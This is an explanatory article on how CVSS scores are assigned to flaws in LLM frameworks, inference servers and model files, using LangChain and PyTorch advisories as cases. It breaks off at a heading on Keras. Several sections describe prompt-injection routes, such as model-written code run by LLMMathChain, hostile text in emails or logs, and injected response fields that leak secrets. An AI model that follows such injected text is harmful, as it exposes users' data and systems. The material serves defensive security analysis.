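# Reasonable worst-case assumptions when scoring flaws in base models and LLM frameworks

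## How severity scores work and why shared AI components are hard to score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public standard that rates the severity of software security flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns and maintains it. Software makers often publish a CVSS score when they announce a flaw, and customers use it to help decide what to fix first. This works best for a finished product, whose maker knows roughly what it does and who can reach it. Applications built on large language models (LLMs) consist largely of shared components, and the maker of a shared component knows much less about how it will be used and who will be able to reach it. In its user guide to CVSS version 3.1, FIRST (2019) tells people scoring a flaw in a code library to assume the reasonable worst case, which is roughly the most dangerous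 use they can plausibly expect.

A flaw in LangChain, a code library for building applications on language models, shows why shared components are hard to score. Developers who use LangChain often write a prompt template, a text with blanks that the program fills in before it sends the text to the model. The flaw, which became public in November 2025, is in how LangChain handles these templates. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025), the official entry for the flaw, it affects applications that accept the template itself from an untrusted source. An application is not affected if outsiders supply only the words that go into the blanks.

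The flaw has no effect on a travel site where the developers wrote the template and customers just type in a destination. But if a service lets customers upload their own templates, a hostile customer can write a blank that reaches into the running program's internal objects and, as Red Hat's *CVE-2025-65106* explains, may read environment variables and configuration data. Developers often keep passwords and access keys there, and an attacker who found an administrator's key could then take over the service. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) is more cautious, saying that worse attacks are possible, depending on which objects the application passes to the template.

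Both applications contain the same faulty code, but the advisory normally gives a single score. TuxCare's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) lists a score of 8.3, which CVSS classes as High, but an accurate score for the travel site would be 0.

### The layers of an LLM application

A request to an LLM application passes through several pieces of software, usually from different makers. The application sends the user's words to a framework, which combines them with instructions and perhaps with documents from a database. The framework sends the result to an inference server, which runs the base model on it and returns the answer through the framework to the application. The application may then only display the answer, or act on it by sending an email or running code.

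| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Produces text from text; many unrelated applications share it | The developer that trained it. Anyone who downloads a copy can retrain that copy |
| Inference server, such as vLLM | Loads the model and answers requests to it | Maintainers write the code. Whoever runs the server decides which networks can reach it |
| LLM framework, such as LangChain | Builds prompts and connects the model to data and tools | Maintainers write the code. Application developers choose which functions to call, and with whose data |
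| Application | Serves the end user | The company or person that builds it, who also decides what the model may read and do |

The division is not always clean. A company that rents access to a model over the internet leaves the two lowest layers to the model's provider, while a company that downloads a model may run everything itself. In either case, the people who can repair a shared component seldom know how others have deployed it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that vendors typically publish only a general score because they may not know how customers deploy their products.

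FIRST has acknowledged the same gap in the standard itself. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) includes an optional urgency rating that may pass from the library's maintainer through distributors and product makers to the consumer. FIRST considers the last product maker before the consumer best placed to judge urgency. For a flaw in LangChain, that is usually the application's developer, who did not write the faulty code and usually does not write its advisory.

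### What a CVSS score contains

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) traces CVSS to a working group that the US government's National Infrastructure Advisory Council set up in 2003. FIRST took over CVSS in 2005. The versions now in use are 3.1, from 2019, and 4.0, from November 2023.

To score a flaw, a scorer answers a fixed list of questions, which CVSS calls metrics. Base metrics cover what stays the same over time and for every user, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Threat metrics, called temporal metrics in version 3.1, cover what changes over time, mainly whether attackers have working exploit code. Environmental metrics cover one organisation's setup, such as a firewall in front of the vulnerable machine or the sensitivity of the data on it. The software's maker usually supplies the base metrics, and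 customers can add the environmental ones to recalculate the score for their own installation.

Version 3.1 has eight base metrics. Each answer except the one for scope stands for a constant in the formula.

| Metric | What the scorer judges | Answers and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack works at will or needs preparation | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
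| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something first | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other components | Unchanged or Changed; the answer selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much secrecy, trustworthiness or service the victim loses, judged separately | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

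The constants for privileges are those for unchanged scope; changed scope raises Low to 0.68 and High to 0.5.

The answers form the vector string, a compact code that should accompany every published score. One string begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, which means that an attacker can attack over a network at will, without an account or any help from a victim. It ends with S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H, which means that the damage stays within one security boundary but the affected component completely loses confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a shared component, the string matters more than the score because it shows which answers the scorer assumed.

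CVSS also sorts scores into bands: None at 0.0, Low from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 upward. The bands are optional, but organisations set requirements based on scores. FIRST says the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants that process credit cards to show that none of their systems has a flaw scored 4.0 or higher.

### From assumptions to a number

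FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* sets out the base formula. For a flaw with unchanged scope it is:

```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
Impact         = 6.42 × ISS
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Base score     = Roundup( min(Impact + Exploitability, 10) )
```

ISS stands for impact sub-score. Roundup rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If the impact is zero, the score is 0, no matter how easy the attack is.

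For the vector string above, the calculation runs as follows:

- ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Base score = Roundup(5.87 + 3.89) = Roundup(9.76) = 9.8

This is the highest score that version 3.1 allows while scope stays unchanged. A multiplier of 1.08 applies only when scope changes, according to FIRST's specification and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. Applying it here would push the total above 10, and the cap would then produce an incorrect score of 10.0.

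Small differences in the answers change the score a lot. If the attacker must work locally instead of over a network, the score falls from 9.8 to 8.4 and the flaw drops from Critical to High. If the attacker can work over the network but gains only some restricted information, the score is 5.3. The person scoring a library often cannot know which of these descriptions fits, because that depends on somebody else's program.

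A later LangChain flaw shows how much scope alone can change a score. The flaw, in functions that convert a program's objects into text for storage, let attackers extract secrets. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists it at 9.3. Its vector describes an attack as easy as the one in the calculation above, with changed scope, a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability. If the scorer had judged that the damage stayed within LangChain's own security boundary, the score would have been 8.2 with the other metrics unchanged. That boundary is hard to define for a library that runs inside other people's software.

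The formula is in a sense arbitrary. A group of CVSS maintainers sorted real flaws by severity, and hired mathematicians then fitted an equation to their judgments. Mell and colleagues tested the fit by asking 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to rank 66 vectors that together described 90 per cent of the flaws in the main US database. The official scores were on average 0.13 points, and never more than 0.40 points, from the nearest set of scores that agreed with the experts' combined ranking. This is a good result for the formula, but the experts received vectors with every answer already filled in. The study therefore did not test whether scorers fill them in correctly, and one doubtful answer can shift a score by ten times the average error.

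### Version 4.0

Version 4.0 replaces the scope metric with two sets of impact metrics, one for the vulnerable system and one for any subsequent systems the attack harms. It also replaces the formula with a lookup table based on experts' ranking of 270 groups of similar vectors by severity, and it adjusts the score for a vector's position within its group.

Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable. The vector that scores 9.8 in version 3.1 has a close counterpart in version 4.0, which FIRST scores at 9.3. Advisories for AI software currently use both versions. The LangChain template flaw has a version 4.0 vector, while the storage flaw, published a month later in the same library, has a version 3.1 vector. There seems to be no published count of which version is more common, so anyone comparing two AI advisories should first check the prefix of each vector string, which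 identifies the version.

### Who publishes the score

Each publicly known flaw receives an entry with a unique number, called a CVE record. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the numbers and often supply the first score. They include software vendors and GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects. GCVE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists GitHub as the CNA for the LangChain storage flaw. Databases such as OSV and GitLab's then republish the details, and a distributor may add its own rating. Red Hat, for example, rated the template flaw Important instead of Moderate because it judged that attackers could reach the program's internals.

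For years, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs, gave flaws a second score, and they did not always agree with the CNA. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) compares the NVD's ratings with those of HiddenLayer, an AI security company that is also a CNA. HiddenLayer rated one flaw High for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The NVD's analysts chose Low, Low and None, because the leaked information did not appear sensitive and they found no effect on availability. With unchanged scope, that difference alone lowers the score by about 3.4 points.

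Such comparisons will become rarer. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would no longer routinely score flaws that the CNA had already scored, though users can still request a separate score by email (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, faster than the agency could process them. They have kept growing, and Abdullahi (2026) reported in November that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000. For many flaws in LLM frameworks and inference servers, the CNA's assumptions about deployment are now likely to be the only ones reflected in the published score.

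### Severity and risk

A CVSS base score measures severity: how bad a successful attack would be and how easily an attacker could carry it out. Risk also depends on whether anyone is attacking, whether a given organisation is exposed and what it stands to lose. FIRST warns against using CVSS alone to assess risk, and revised the text of version 3.1 partly because people were doing so. Version 4.0 assumes that attackers have a working exploit unless someone enters better information, but FIRST estimates that only three to five per cent of CVEs have known exploits.

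The template flaw's 8.3 depends on that assumption. TuxCare's vector leaves every threat and environmental metric undefined, and version 4.0 treats each undefined security requirement as High, as though a breach would be catastrophic for the organisation. In an assessment of 21 November 2025, included in MITRE's record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none", the technical impact as partial and the attack as not automatable. A security team that ranked its repairs by the published 8.3 alone would give the travel site and the template service the same priority.

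## The rule for scoring a library and what counts as reasonable

FIRST's rule for scoring flaws in "software libraries (and similar)" is in section 3.9 of its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), which does not define "similar". LangChain is plainly a library. An inference server such as vLLM runs as its own program, so it is less clear that section 3.9 applies to it. The idea behind the section applies anyway, because according to FIRST's specification, every base score assumes the "reasonable worst-case impact across different deployed environments".

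### Scoring a library without seeing the program

FIRST illustrates the reasonable worst case with a library that converts images. Programs that accept images from untrusted sources over a network could reasonably use such a library, so the scorer assumes that one does and that it passes images to the library without checking that they are valid. If the flaw concerns incoming data, the attack vector is Network.

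A library runs inside another program and generally has that program's privileges, which an attacker who controls the library can use. If the library might run with high privileges, the scorer should assume that it does, which raises the impact metrics. This assumption is separate from the metric for the privileges an attacker needs.

The scorer should then write the assumptions down. FIRST asks for this only "when possible", but in the image example it tells the scorer to explain the choice of Network in the vulnerability summary. The vector string has no place for an explanation, so AV:N looks the same whether the scorer knows or only assumes that attackers can reach the flaw over a network. For the image library, a sufficient note might be "Scored for a program that accepts images from the public, does not check them and runs with administrator rights."

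The scorer may not lower the score on the grounds that outsiders would struggle to find out which programs contain the library. FIRST tells scorers to assume the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, including its general configuration and default defences.

Makers of products that contain the library must then reassess the metrics for their own product. In FIRST's example, a program that opens only local files gets an attack vector of Local, although FIRST's advice elsewhere on malicious files complicates the choice between Local and Network. A program scores 0 if it never calls the faulty function or does not support the mode that triggers the flaw, because an attacker cannot reach the flaw.

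FIRST gives no numbers for the first two outcomes, but they follow from the version 3.1 formula. The table below is for an easy attack that needs no account and no help from a user, assuming that high privileges make all three impacts High and normal privileges make them Low.

| Program that contains the image library | Runs with high privileges | Runs with normal privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts images over a network | 9.8 | 7.3 |
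| Opens only local files | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Never calls the faulty function | 0 | 0 |

Here the assumption about privileges adds 2.5 points, while moving from local files to a network adds 1.4. The network adds even less in version 4.0, where FIRST scores a comparable flaw at 9.3 over a network and 8.6 locally.

In CVSS version 4.0, FIRST counts a system as affected if its user or operator must do something about the flaw, and an affected system cannot have a base score of 0.0. A product maker who publishes a 0 is therefore telling customers that they need not act. For the library's own CVE record, however, the NVD does not assess vectors that have no impact, because under the CVE Program's definition a flaw without any impact should not have a record.

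### Preconditions and vulnerable configurations

The library rule first appeared in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, together with a rule called "Assume Vulnerable Configurations". Many flaws are dangerous only if someone has switched on a particular option. Under version 3.0, a scorer could treat that option as an obstacle for the attacker, because the explanation of attack complexity mentioned "the presence of certain system configuration settings". FIRST deleted those words, and the scorer now assumes that the software is in the configuration the attack needs, as long as that configuration is reasonable.

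FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System v3.1* (2019) includes a worked example that scores a flaw in the database program MySQL. The attack succeeds only if the database copies its data to other servers, which not every installation does. FIRST assumes that copying is on and rates the attack complexity Low, which gives a score of 6.4. A High rating would have given 4.9.

The base score therefore does not measure how many installations are at risk. A flaw that affects every copy of a program can have the same score as one that affects only the few copies that have an unusual option switched on.

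FIRST considers a configuration unreasonable if it deliberately leaves the target vulnerable, for instance by disabling security features, or if it conflicts with the documentation, for instance by using a non-default setting that the vendor says nobody should ever use. In the version 4.0 specification, FIRST still instructs scorers to assume the vulnerable configuration but omits the condition that it be reasonable, and the version 4.0 user guide does not restore that condition. Read literally, the specification now requires scorers to assume even a setting that the vendor forbids. FIRST probably did not intend this, since the base score as a whole still assumes a reasonable worst case.

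Some attacks remain difficult even when the software is in the vulnerable configuration. The attacker may have to intercept traffic between two machines, win a race by acting in the brief interval between two steps of a program, or get around a defence such as address space layout randomisation, which makes a program's data harder to find in memory. In version 3.1, any of these can make the attack complexity High. FIRST came to think that a single penalty hid significant differences between them, so it split the metric in version 4.0. Attack Complexity now covers only getting around defences. A new metric, Attack Requirements (AT), covers conditions that arise from how the software is deployed or how it runs, and can be None or Present.

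| What the attack needs | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| An optional setting that someone has switched on | No effect, because the scorer assumes that it is on | No effect under the configuration rule, but some scorers choose Attack Requirements: Present |
| Success in a race | Attack Complexity: High | Attack Requirements: Present |
| A position on the network between two victims | Attack Complexity: High | Attack Requirements: Present |
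| A way around a built-in defence such as memory randomisation | Attack Complexity: High | Attack Complexity: High |

The uncertainty about optional settings comes from the definition of Attack Requirements. FIRST tells scorers to choose Present if the attack depends on "specific deployment and execution conditions", and None if the attacker can expect to succeed against all or most instances of the vulnerability. If an attack needs an option that few installations use, Present seems correct. But if the scorer must assume that the option is on, the option should not affect the choice.

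Published scores for one flaw in the web server NGINX differ on this point. The flaw is in a module for video files, and an attacker can use it only if someone has built NGINX with that module and enabled it in the configuration. Cyphere's *Understanding the latest CVSS 4.0* (2023), a set of slides from a security company, lists Attack Requirements as Present, partly because neither condition is the default, for a score of 7.3. With None instead, the score would be 8.5, the figure in FIRST's user guide for an identical vector. Under version 3.1, Cyphere lists the attack complexity as High, for a score of 7.0, while OSV's *CVE-2022-41741* (2022) lists it as Low, for a score of 7.8.

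The two rules fit together best if Attack Requirements covers only conditions that the attacker still faces once the option is on. FIRST's only two examples for Present, a race and the need to sit between two machines on a network, are both conditions of this kind. On this reading, the fact that the option is not on by default would not count in the NGINX case. Cyphere's other reason is that the attacker must place a file on the server and get NGINX to serve it, but the Privileges Required metric already covers much of that. The reading also suits FIRST's newer advice to customers, which lists an organisation's standard configuration as a reason to change the environmental version of Attack Requirements. The customer fills in that version, not the library's scorer.

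### Which consequences count

FIRST is stricter about damage than about access. In section 3.3 of its user guide, it tells scorers to count only a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. It illustrates this with two flaws that each reveal an administrator's password.

In one case, a stranger sends a request to a web server and gets the password back. The stranger might later use it to log in and take over the machine, but the scorer does not know whether there is a login prompt the stranger can reach. Only confidentiality therefore counts as High, and FIRST scores the flaw at 7.5 in version 3.1. Counting a takeover as well would have raised the score to 9.8. In the other case, the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and can log out and back in as the administrator. All three impacts count as High, and the score is 7.8 even though the attacker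 has to start from inside. The first vector printed for this example in the version 4.0 guide mistakenly marks a loss of availability where the text describes a loss of confidentiality.

FIRST applied the same limit when it scored Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone read parts of a server's memory. That memory could contain passwords and encryption keys. FIRST notes that attackers could use these for further attacks, but it still rated the impact on integrity and availability as None, for a score of 7.5.

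The template flaw in LangChain raises the same issue because it may reveal access keys. Under the Heartbleed precedent, a stolen key counts as a High loss of confidentiality. The scorer counts what the attacker could do with the key afterwards only if the scorer has good reason to think the attacker can use it.

The scorer of a library assumes that an unidentified program uses it and runs with high privileges, but may not assume that this program has a login page. FIRST does not explain the difference. One possible justification is that a library's privileges determine what the flaw itself lets an attacker do, whereas logging in with a stolen password is a further step that depends on another part of the system.

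### Publishing more than one base score

In section 3.10, FIRST allows a scorer to publish several base scores for one flaw if it affects several product versions, platforms or operating systems. In its example, an attack is easy on an old operating system but hard on a newer one with better built-in protection. The scorer must state which versions or systems each score covers and give the full set of base metrics for each score. If several scores apply but the scorer provides only one, it must be the highest.

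In section 3.10, FIRST does not mention different uses of the same software. The travel site and the template service described earlier could run the same version of LangChain on the same operating system, so the section does not clearly allow LangChain's maintainers to publish a separate base score for each. Under section 3.9, the developers of the two applications would score the flaw for their own applications. The maintainers could still describe both situations in the text of an advisory.

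When several scores apply, the scorer must publish the highest. The scorer still has to decide which uses are reasonable enough to consider, so the rule doesn't require imagining the most damaging use possible, though it is easy to misread that way.

### Possible meanings of "reasonable"

In its version 3.1 guide, FIRST calls something reasonable if most informed people would consider it "just, rational, appropriate, ordinary or usual in the circumstances". The version 4.0 guide defines the whole phrase, "reasonable worst case", as the worst plausible path to exploitation left after the scorer has discounted "unreasonable high-impact low-likelihood paths". The path should be one that an experienced analyst could foresee, and a footnote refers to foreseeability in US law. In January 2026, FIRST added in its guide for customers that the scenario should match how people typically deploy and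 exploit the software.

These explanations differ, since an experienced analyst can foresee many atypical uses. The version 4.0 definition is also partly circular, because it relies on the word "unreasonable" and sets no threshold for how unlikely a path must be before the scorer can ignore it.

FIRST's worked examples for version 3.1 give a better idea of what it has in mind.

| Flaw | What FIRST assumed | Score |
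|---|---|---|
| POODLE, in an old encryption protocol that OpenSSL and other products used | The encryption library handles network traffic | 3.1 |
| CVE-2014-0224, in OpenSSL | The program encrypts network traffic, not just files on disk | 7.4 |
| Shellshock, in the command interpreter Bash | A web server passes requests from strangers to a simple script | 9.8 |
| CVE-2014-2019, in Apple's iOS | The phone has no PIN | 4.6 |

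A worst-case deployment does not always mean a high score. POODLE scores low because the attacker still has to intercept traffic and trick a victim, and gets only limited information.

Defining a reasonable use as the most common one would match only part of FIRST's guidance. The POODLE example comes close to that definition, because it assumes network traffic on the grounds that programs "typically" use such a library that way. But FIRST scored Shellshock as an attack through a web server, although people mostly use Bash by typing commands into it. FIRST also tells the scorer to assume high privileges if the library *might* have them, however rarely it does. The most common use would also be a poor standard for LLM frameworks. If most LangChain developers write their own templates, which seems likely, the template flaw would score 0 despite the danger to services that accept templates from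 customers.

Scorers could instead assume only the uses that maintainers document, but this would exclude more than FIRST does. The version 3.1 rule gives the approach some support, since it treats a setting that the vendor has ruled out as unreasonable. However, FIRST excludes only what conflicts with the documentation, and most documentation does not mention most uses. The image example depends on a program that fails to check its input, which no maintainer is likely to recommend. A standard based on documentation would also let maintainers lower their own scores by describing fewer uses.

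Scoring a library by its worst reasonable use works better than scoring it by its worst known use, because the scorer cannot see most of the programs that use the library, and a new library may have no known users. For the image library, FIRST requires only that programs accepting untrusted images would reasonably use it, so the scorer does not have to find one. If known uses set the standard, a single reckless installation could also determine the score for everyone. The worst known use would be easier to defend, because the scorer could point to a real program, and it would suit Shellshock, since real web servers did pass requests to Bash. For CVE-2014-0224, FIRST even writes that the scorer must assume "the usage that has the worst consequences".

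The last candidate is the worst use anyone can conceive of, which FIRST rejects outright in the guide for customers. Its treatment of CVE-2014-0224 is consistent with that. After mentioning the worst consequences, FIRST chooses a program that encrypts network traffic, a very ordinary use of OpenSSL, rather than one that runs in a hospital or a power station. The NVD assumes the worst when a vendor withholds details, but that policy covers missing facts about the flaw, not the range of programs that might contain it.

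The iPhone example is harder to classify as reasonable or unreasonable. A phone without a PIN lacks a basic protection, and FIRST calls it unreasonable to deliberately disable security features. But perhaps an owner who never set a PIN has not disabled anything. Many people might leave their phones without one, so an analyst could easily foresee it.

The examples best support counting a use as reasonable if an experienced analyst would expect some developers or owners to adopt it, even if the analyst cannot name one who has. This is close to the version 4.0 definition, but it is not a test, because FIRST does not specify what share of deployments is enough or what evidence a scorer needs.

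The examples also don't always score the worst plausible attack. For a flaw in the web application server Apache Tomcat, FIRST describes one attack in which a user with high privileges replaces a file and another in which an outsider tricks someone into installing a malicious file. It scores the first, at 4.2, without saying why it chose that one. The second would score 5.3 if the outsider needs no privileges and the damage is the same.

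Two careful scorers can therefore follow the rules and still score the LangChain template flaw differently. One may think that some developers will inevitably let customers upload templates, and so assume a network attack by a stranger. The other may consider this as unreasonable as letting strangers upload program code, and assume that only trusted staff can supply a template. The second scorer would rate the privileges required as High. In version 3.1, that lowers the score for an otherwise easy attack with a High loss of confidentiality from 7.5 to 4.9.

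## Which inputs to assume hostile in an LLM framework

As with the LangChain template flaw, the score for most flaws in LLM frameworks depends on who controls the input. A framework takes in templates from developers, answers from a model and model files from the internet, and its maintainers rarely know which of these an attacker can tamper with. Assuming that an attacker controls the input is more reasonable for some of these than for others.

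### Templates

The original advisory, GitHub's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2025), lists users, outside services and databases as untrusted sources of templates. In it, LangChain's maintainers say that most applications either use no templates or hard-code them, and so "are not vulnerable". They give no figures, and there seems to be no published count.

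The damage a hostile template can do also depends on what the application passes to it. If the application passes only plain strings, which the maintainers call the common case, the template reveals little. If it passes whole chat messages, an attacker can move from those objects to other parts of the program and reach the environment variables. The worst case therefore requires an application that accepts templates from untrusted sources and gives them access to complex objects.

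The vector in MITRE's record implies both, since it combines a network attack by a stranger with a High loss of confidentiality. It also rates Attack Requirements as Present, with no stated reason. GitHub, which scored the flaw, may have been thinking of the untrusted template, the complex objects or both. A rating of None would raise the score only from 8.3 to about 8.8. Half a point is a small reduction for a condition that most applications do not meet, but perhaps there should be no reduction at all if the scorer must assume the vulnerable configuration anyway.

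Red Hat scored the flaw separately under version 3.1, which has no metric for attack requirements, and gave it a preliminary 8.2. The vector does not record the condition, but Red Hat explains in the accompanying statement that the attack works over a network whenever an application accepts templates from users.

GitHub's advisory comes close to stating its assumption properly. It lists affected and unaffected uses separately, with sample code for each, so a developer can tell in a few minutes whether an application is at risk. But it does not connect those lists to the score, so a reader has to infer that the 8.3 score describes an application from the "high risk" list that also passes complex objects to its templates. MITRE's record keeps the condition about untrusted templates but leaves out the remark that most applications are safe.

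The maintainers do not treat every hostile template as a flaw in LangChain. Of the three template formats the library supports, they called the problem a vulnerability in one, Python's f-string format, and tightened the other two as a precaution. They later reversed the change for Jinja2, the most powerful of the three, because it broke legitimate templates and because they intend Jinja2 only for templates from trusted sources. LangChain should therefore withstand a stranger's f-string template, but a developer who accepts a stranger's Jinja2 template is misusing the library. A scorer who follows the documentation would probably assume that f-string templates can be hostile but that Jinja2 templates are trusted.

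#### A similar flaw with a much lower score

In April 2026 the maintainers disclosed that their fix had missed two types of template, one for structured data and one for images, as well as blanks nested inside other blanks. According to GitHub's *LangChain has incomplete f-string validation in prompt templates* (2026), the new flaw also matters only to applications that accept untrusted templates. Yet its score is 5.3 (Medium).

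This vector and Red Hat's vector for the earlier flaw both use version 3.1 and differ only in their ratings for damage. In both, a stranger can easily attack over a network without anyone's help.

| Flaw | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original template flaw, as Red Hat scored it | High | Low | None | 8.2 |
| Incomplete repair, as GitHub scored it | Low | None | None | 5.3 |

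Some of that difference is real, since the nested blanks usually just cause an error. But templates of the two missed types could still expose internal data if an application gave them complex objects. The maintainers gave this little weight because applications that let customers write templates often give those templates only a few simple values, while applications that work with complex objects often have their own developers write the templates. They write that the most harmful scenario "is plausible but is not representative of all LangChain applications".

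This does not obviously justify a 5.3. FIRST's version 4.0 definition depends on plausibility, so a scenario that the maintainers call plausible should arguably count, and a High loss of confidentiality would raise the score to 7.5. FIRST's later advice to match typical deployments supports the lower score. Either approach is defensible, but GitHub's scores for the two LangChain flaws don't follow the same one.

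### Text written by a model

LLMMathChain, a component of early versions of LangChain, answered math questions by having a model write a short Python program, which LangChain then ran. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an attacker could use this component to run any code in versions up to 0.0.131 through prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

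*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to risks for companies and public authorities, describes a website that lets visitors type mathematical problems in ordinary language and forwards them to a model. The model returns code, which the website runs. An attacker words a problem so that the model writes harmful code, which might encrypt a connected database or send back its contents. The attacker never sends the website any code, so a filter that looks for code in visitors' input could miss the attack.

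MITRE issued the CVE record for LangChain's LLMMathChain in April 2023 without a severity score. In February 2025, CISA added a score of 9.8, which assumes that an attacker without an account can easily exploit the flaw over a network and gain full control. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-29374* lists the same CVSS vector. These assumptions suit a public website, but people also used LangChain in private tools. The CVSS 3.1 formula gives the following scores if the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability all stay High and only the source of the hostile text changes.

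| Who can put hostile text in front of the model | Changed metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any visitor to a public website | None | 9.8 |
| Only people with an ordinary account | Privileges Required: Low | 8.8 |
| The author of a web page that a user must ask the model to read | User Interaction: Required | 8.8 |
| Only administrators | Privileges Required: High | 7.2 |
| Nobody except the developer | No attacker can reach the flaw | 0 |

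#### Why the model does not make its input safe

A careful programmer treats data from outside, and anything derived from it, as untrusted until the program has checked it. If a program copies a stranger's text into a report, the report is untrusted too.

It is also reasonable to treat a model's output as hostile. The framework joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into a single text, and the model generates its answer from all of it. Someone who wrote one paragraph of that text can influence the answer, and may be able to get the model to reproduce particular words or code exactly. The developer can add an instruction to ignore such attempts, but models do not follow it reliably. The output is safe to run or store only if ordinary code checks it first, or if the program runs it somewhere it can do no harm.

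The attacker may be someone other than the application's user. An assistant that reads email takes in text from anyone who knows the address. Even data that looks internal can contain text written by outsiders. For example, a company might use a model to summarise its web server logs, which record whatever URLs visitors choose to request.

The assumption of hostile input fails if the model sees only text from the developer. For example, outsiders cannot influence the output of a program that translates a fixed list of product names, unless someone has tampered with the model. People scoring framework flaws can seldom rely on this exception, because developers choose frameworks such as LangChain largely to connect models to users, documents and tools.

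Attack complexity can reasonably be scored Low even though prompt injection does not always work. A model may refuse a request or produce code that fails, but an attacker who can send one question to a public website can usually send a hundred with little effort. CISA rated the complexity of the LLMMathChain attack Low and also judged that attackers could automate it. An application that blocks a visitor after one suspicious request would be harder to attack, but that protection is part of the application, and someone scoring the library has no reason to assume it.

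#### The storage flaw

The danger of the model's text is obvious in LLMMathChain, because LangChain runs that text as a program. The danger is less obvious in the storage flaw of December 2025. When LangChain converts objects into text for storage, it marks its own objects with a special key. The faulty functions did not distinguish a genuine mark from the same key in ordinary data, so when LangChain read the text back, it could treat an attacker's data as one of its own objects. Some of those objects stand for secrets, and LangChain by default filled in their values from environment variables.

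GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) lists twelve affected uses. Some are obviously risky, such as loading untrusted data directly. Others are routine, such as keeping a conversation's history or using an older method to stream a model's answer. In the routine cases, LangChain calls the faulty functions internally, so a developer may be affected without having decided to store anything.

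The maintainers say the most common attack route is through the extra fields that accompany a model's response. An attacker can control these fields through prompt injection, and LangChain then stores and reloads them while streaming the answer. This makes the assumption behind the score easier to defend than the one for the template flaw, which requires a developer to make the unusual decision to accept templates from strangers. The storage flaw may require only a public chatbot that uses an affected streaming method.

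Scorers agree about who the attacker is and what the attacker gains, and differ only on scope. The CVE Program's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) lists GitHub's score of 9.3, which assumes changed scope. Red Hat chose the same vector. In January 2026 the NVD added its own vector with unchanged scope, for a score of 8.2.

The NVD's answer is more consistent with how scorers treated the template flaw. That flaw can also expose the surrounding application's environment variables, but Red Hat rated its scope as Unchanged, and GitHub recorded no harm to subsequent systems. Red Hat's vectors for the two flaws differ only in scope. It scored the template flaw 8.2 and the other 9.3 because it treated similar secrets as inside LangChain's security boundary in the first case and outside it in the second.

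Red Hat also describes the storage flaw as allowing attackers to run arbitrary code, but the flaw's vector has only a Low loss of integrity and no loss of availability. If a stranger could reliably run any code, all three impacts would normally be High and the score would be at least 9.8. The maintainers are more cautious in GitHub's advisory, where they write that attackers can create objects only from packages LangChain already trusts, though creating some of them may trigger network calls or file operations. The published vectors fit that description better than they fit Red Hat's.

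### Model files

Few developers train their own base model. Most who run one themselves download it as a file that mainly contains the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has traditionally saved weights in a format that can also contain instructions to run code, so opening a stranger's model can be as dangerous as running a stranger's program. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting should load only the weights.

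In 2025 Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run commands even with that setting on. GitHub's advisory, *PyTorch* (2025), notes that PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe and that developers relied on it for protection. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier.

CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025) lists GitHub's score as 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0. The vector describes an easy attack over a network that needs no special conditions, no account and no help from a user. That would fit a website that automatically tests every model people upload, but not a researcher who downloads a model and opens it on a laptop, because the attack then needs the researcher's help. The advisory is only a few sentences long and mentions neither situation. One more sentence would have made the assumption clear, such as "Scored for a service that automatically loads model files from the public."

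Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) keeps the attack vector as Network but rates user interaction as Active, meaning a victim must deliberately do something with the attacker's file. That change alone would lower the base score to 8.6.

#### Different scores for Keras

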